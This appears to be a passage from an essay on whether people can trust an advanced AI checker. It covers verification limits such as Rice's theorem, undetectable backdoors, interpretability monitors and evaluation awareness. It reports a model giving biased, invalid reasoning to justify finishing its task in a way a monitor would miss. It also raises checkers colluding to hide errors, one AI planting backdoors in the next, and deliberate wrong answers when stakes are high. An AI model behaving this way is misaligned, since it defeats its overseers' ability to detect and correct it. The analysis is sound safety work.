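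Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real. Every model in the comparison gave some invalid arguments, and all of these supported the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers think that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task, and systems trained in similar ways could share this bias.

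Developers can measure this overlap by giving several checkers the same faulty papers. If two checkers each miss the errors in 10% of the papers, and 6% are missed by both, the second catches only 40% of the faulty papers that the first misses. Using systems from different developers and hiding each system's verdict from the others may help. Even then, all of them may miss the same error, as happened with seven of the errors Litvak planted. A test with known errors also cannot show whether the systems would cooperate to hide an unknown one.

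### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different approach is to examine the system itself and prove that it will behave safely. Rice's theorem limits how far this can go.

Suppose a computer controls a valve that must never open. A perfect safety tool would determine whether any given program will ever open it. Such a tool could also be used to determine whether any given program halts.

We can show this by taking a program that has nothing to do with the valve and adding an instruction at the end to open it. The valve now opens if and only if the original program halts. Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so no safety tool can decide, for every program, whether it will open the valve. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the argument to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. Rice's theorem does not apply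 to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem and the regress of verifiers among the obstacles to verifying software and AI. Rice's theorem is central to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026). The paper argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable general AI systems while meeting three conditions: it never makes a mistake, it recognizes every safe system, and it finishes in a reasonable time.

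Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if a system is safe today, no algorithm can always determine whether it will still be safe after its next change. Having a second general AI system supervise it does not help, because people would then have to verify the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is no longer general.

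These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs, such as the soundness proof that comes with the proof checker Con-leche. Developers can also put a simple program around a complicated one. Suppose a neural network of any size proposes a dose for a patient, and the last line of the software delivers the smaller of that dose and 5 milligrams. Anyone can prove that the software never delivers more than 5 milligrams at a time, without knowing anything about the network.

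Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can, in principle, verify one fixed system at one moment. A real computer has finite memory, so a program could eventually go through all the computer's possible states. This is hopeless in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Useful proofs instead use the program's structure, as the argument about the 5-milligram limit does.

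A similar reply applies to systems that rewrite themselves. Yampolskiy suggested that, ideally, each generation of such a system would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. People could allow a change only if a kernel accepted the proof. This rule would block some safe changes because nobody could prove them safe, and Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up generality. But people might gladly accept this limit on a system that could still cure diseases and prove theorems.

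The larger obstacle is that developers do not build current AI systems in a way that lets people prove things about their behaviour. Training sets billions of numbers in a network to whatever values earn good results, whether or not anyone can reason about them. Nobody has formally defined safe behaviour for such a system either. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular superintelligence, but people would have to design the system with that proof in mind.

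### Looking inside a trained model

Without a proof, people could still search a trained model for signs of danger, but this search can fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will detect.

Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loans. It treats ordinary applications correctly, but anyone with a secret key can make small changes to an application that cause the model to approve it. Finding such an application without the key would require breaking a method of encryption or digital signature that cryptographers believe to be secure. For some simple kinds of models, even an inspector who can read every number in the model and all its training data cannot distinguish a model with this backdoor from one without it.

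These results are about flaws that somebody plants on purpose, and do not show that ordinary training produces them. They do mean that even when an inspection finds no flaw, people still need to know who trained the system and how. If one AI system trains the next, it could plant such a flaw. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that people can remove or weaken such a flaw without first detecting it, but only in certain settings.

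Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, which could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's good behaviour in tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Work on tools that translate internal activity into text has progressed better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in its everyday operations. The team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

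Anthropic has used such tools to look for a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) describes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An AI judge assigned the scores, so the method needs checking too. The essay also criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

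Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but the reasoning can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A superintelligence could write far more convincing justifications.

### How much evidence, and for which stakes?

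Whether people should rely on an unchecked answer depends on what they would lose if it were wrong. If p is the chance of an error, relying on the answer is worthwhile on average when

p × loss from a wrong answer < (1 − p) × gain from a right one.

Suppose a checker's approval saves a mathematician a month of reading, and a wrong approval would waste eight years of work. Relying on the checker is then barely worthwhile at an error rate of 1%. A random audit of 300 similar papers that found no errors would therefore be enough, provided the checker behaved the same way on the rest. People would need much less evidence to use the checker for choosing which papers to read first, because a mistake would waste only a few days.

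A theorem that hundreds of people will build on should get stronger checks, such as a longer audit, approval from a second system whose errors overlap little with those of the first, and a monitor that looks for deception. Once a checker rarely errs by accident, most of the remaining doubt is about its honesty. A monitor that caught nine out of ten deliberate deceptions would cut the risk from deception to about a tenth of what it was. Nobody can yet show that a monitor would catch that many, especially from a system trying to evade the monitor.

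The evidence for trusting a system must also come from sources that would not all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, widespread misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. It draws on experience with earlier models, the training process and direct tests of alignment, among other evidence. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If so, both the tests and the good record of earlier models could be misleading for the same reason, and together they would provide less assurance than they seem to. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude's approval should count for little, but any faults it finds could be useful.

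If a mistake would do a million times as much harm as a right answer would do good, people need an error rate below one in a million. Even three million correct answers would not establish this for a system that might deliberately answer wrongly only when a case is important enough. Before taking an irreversible step on this scale, people should have a proof they can check or a proven limit on what the system can do. The evidence available in December 2026 would not justify relying on a superintelligent checker's word alone.
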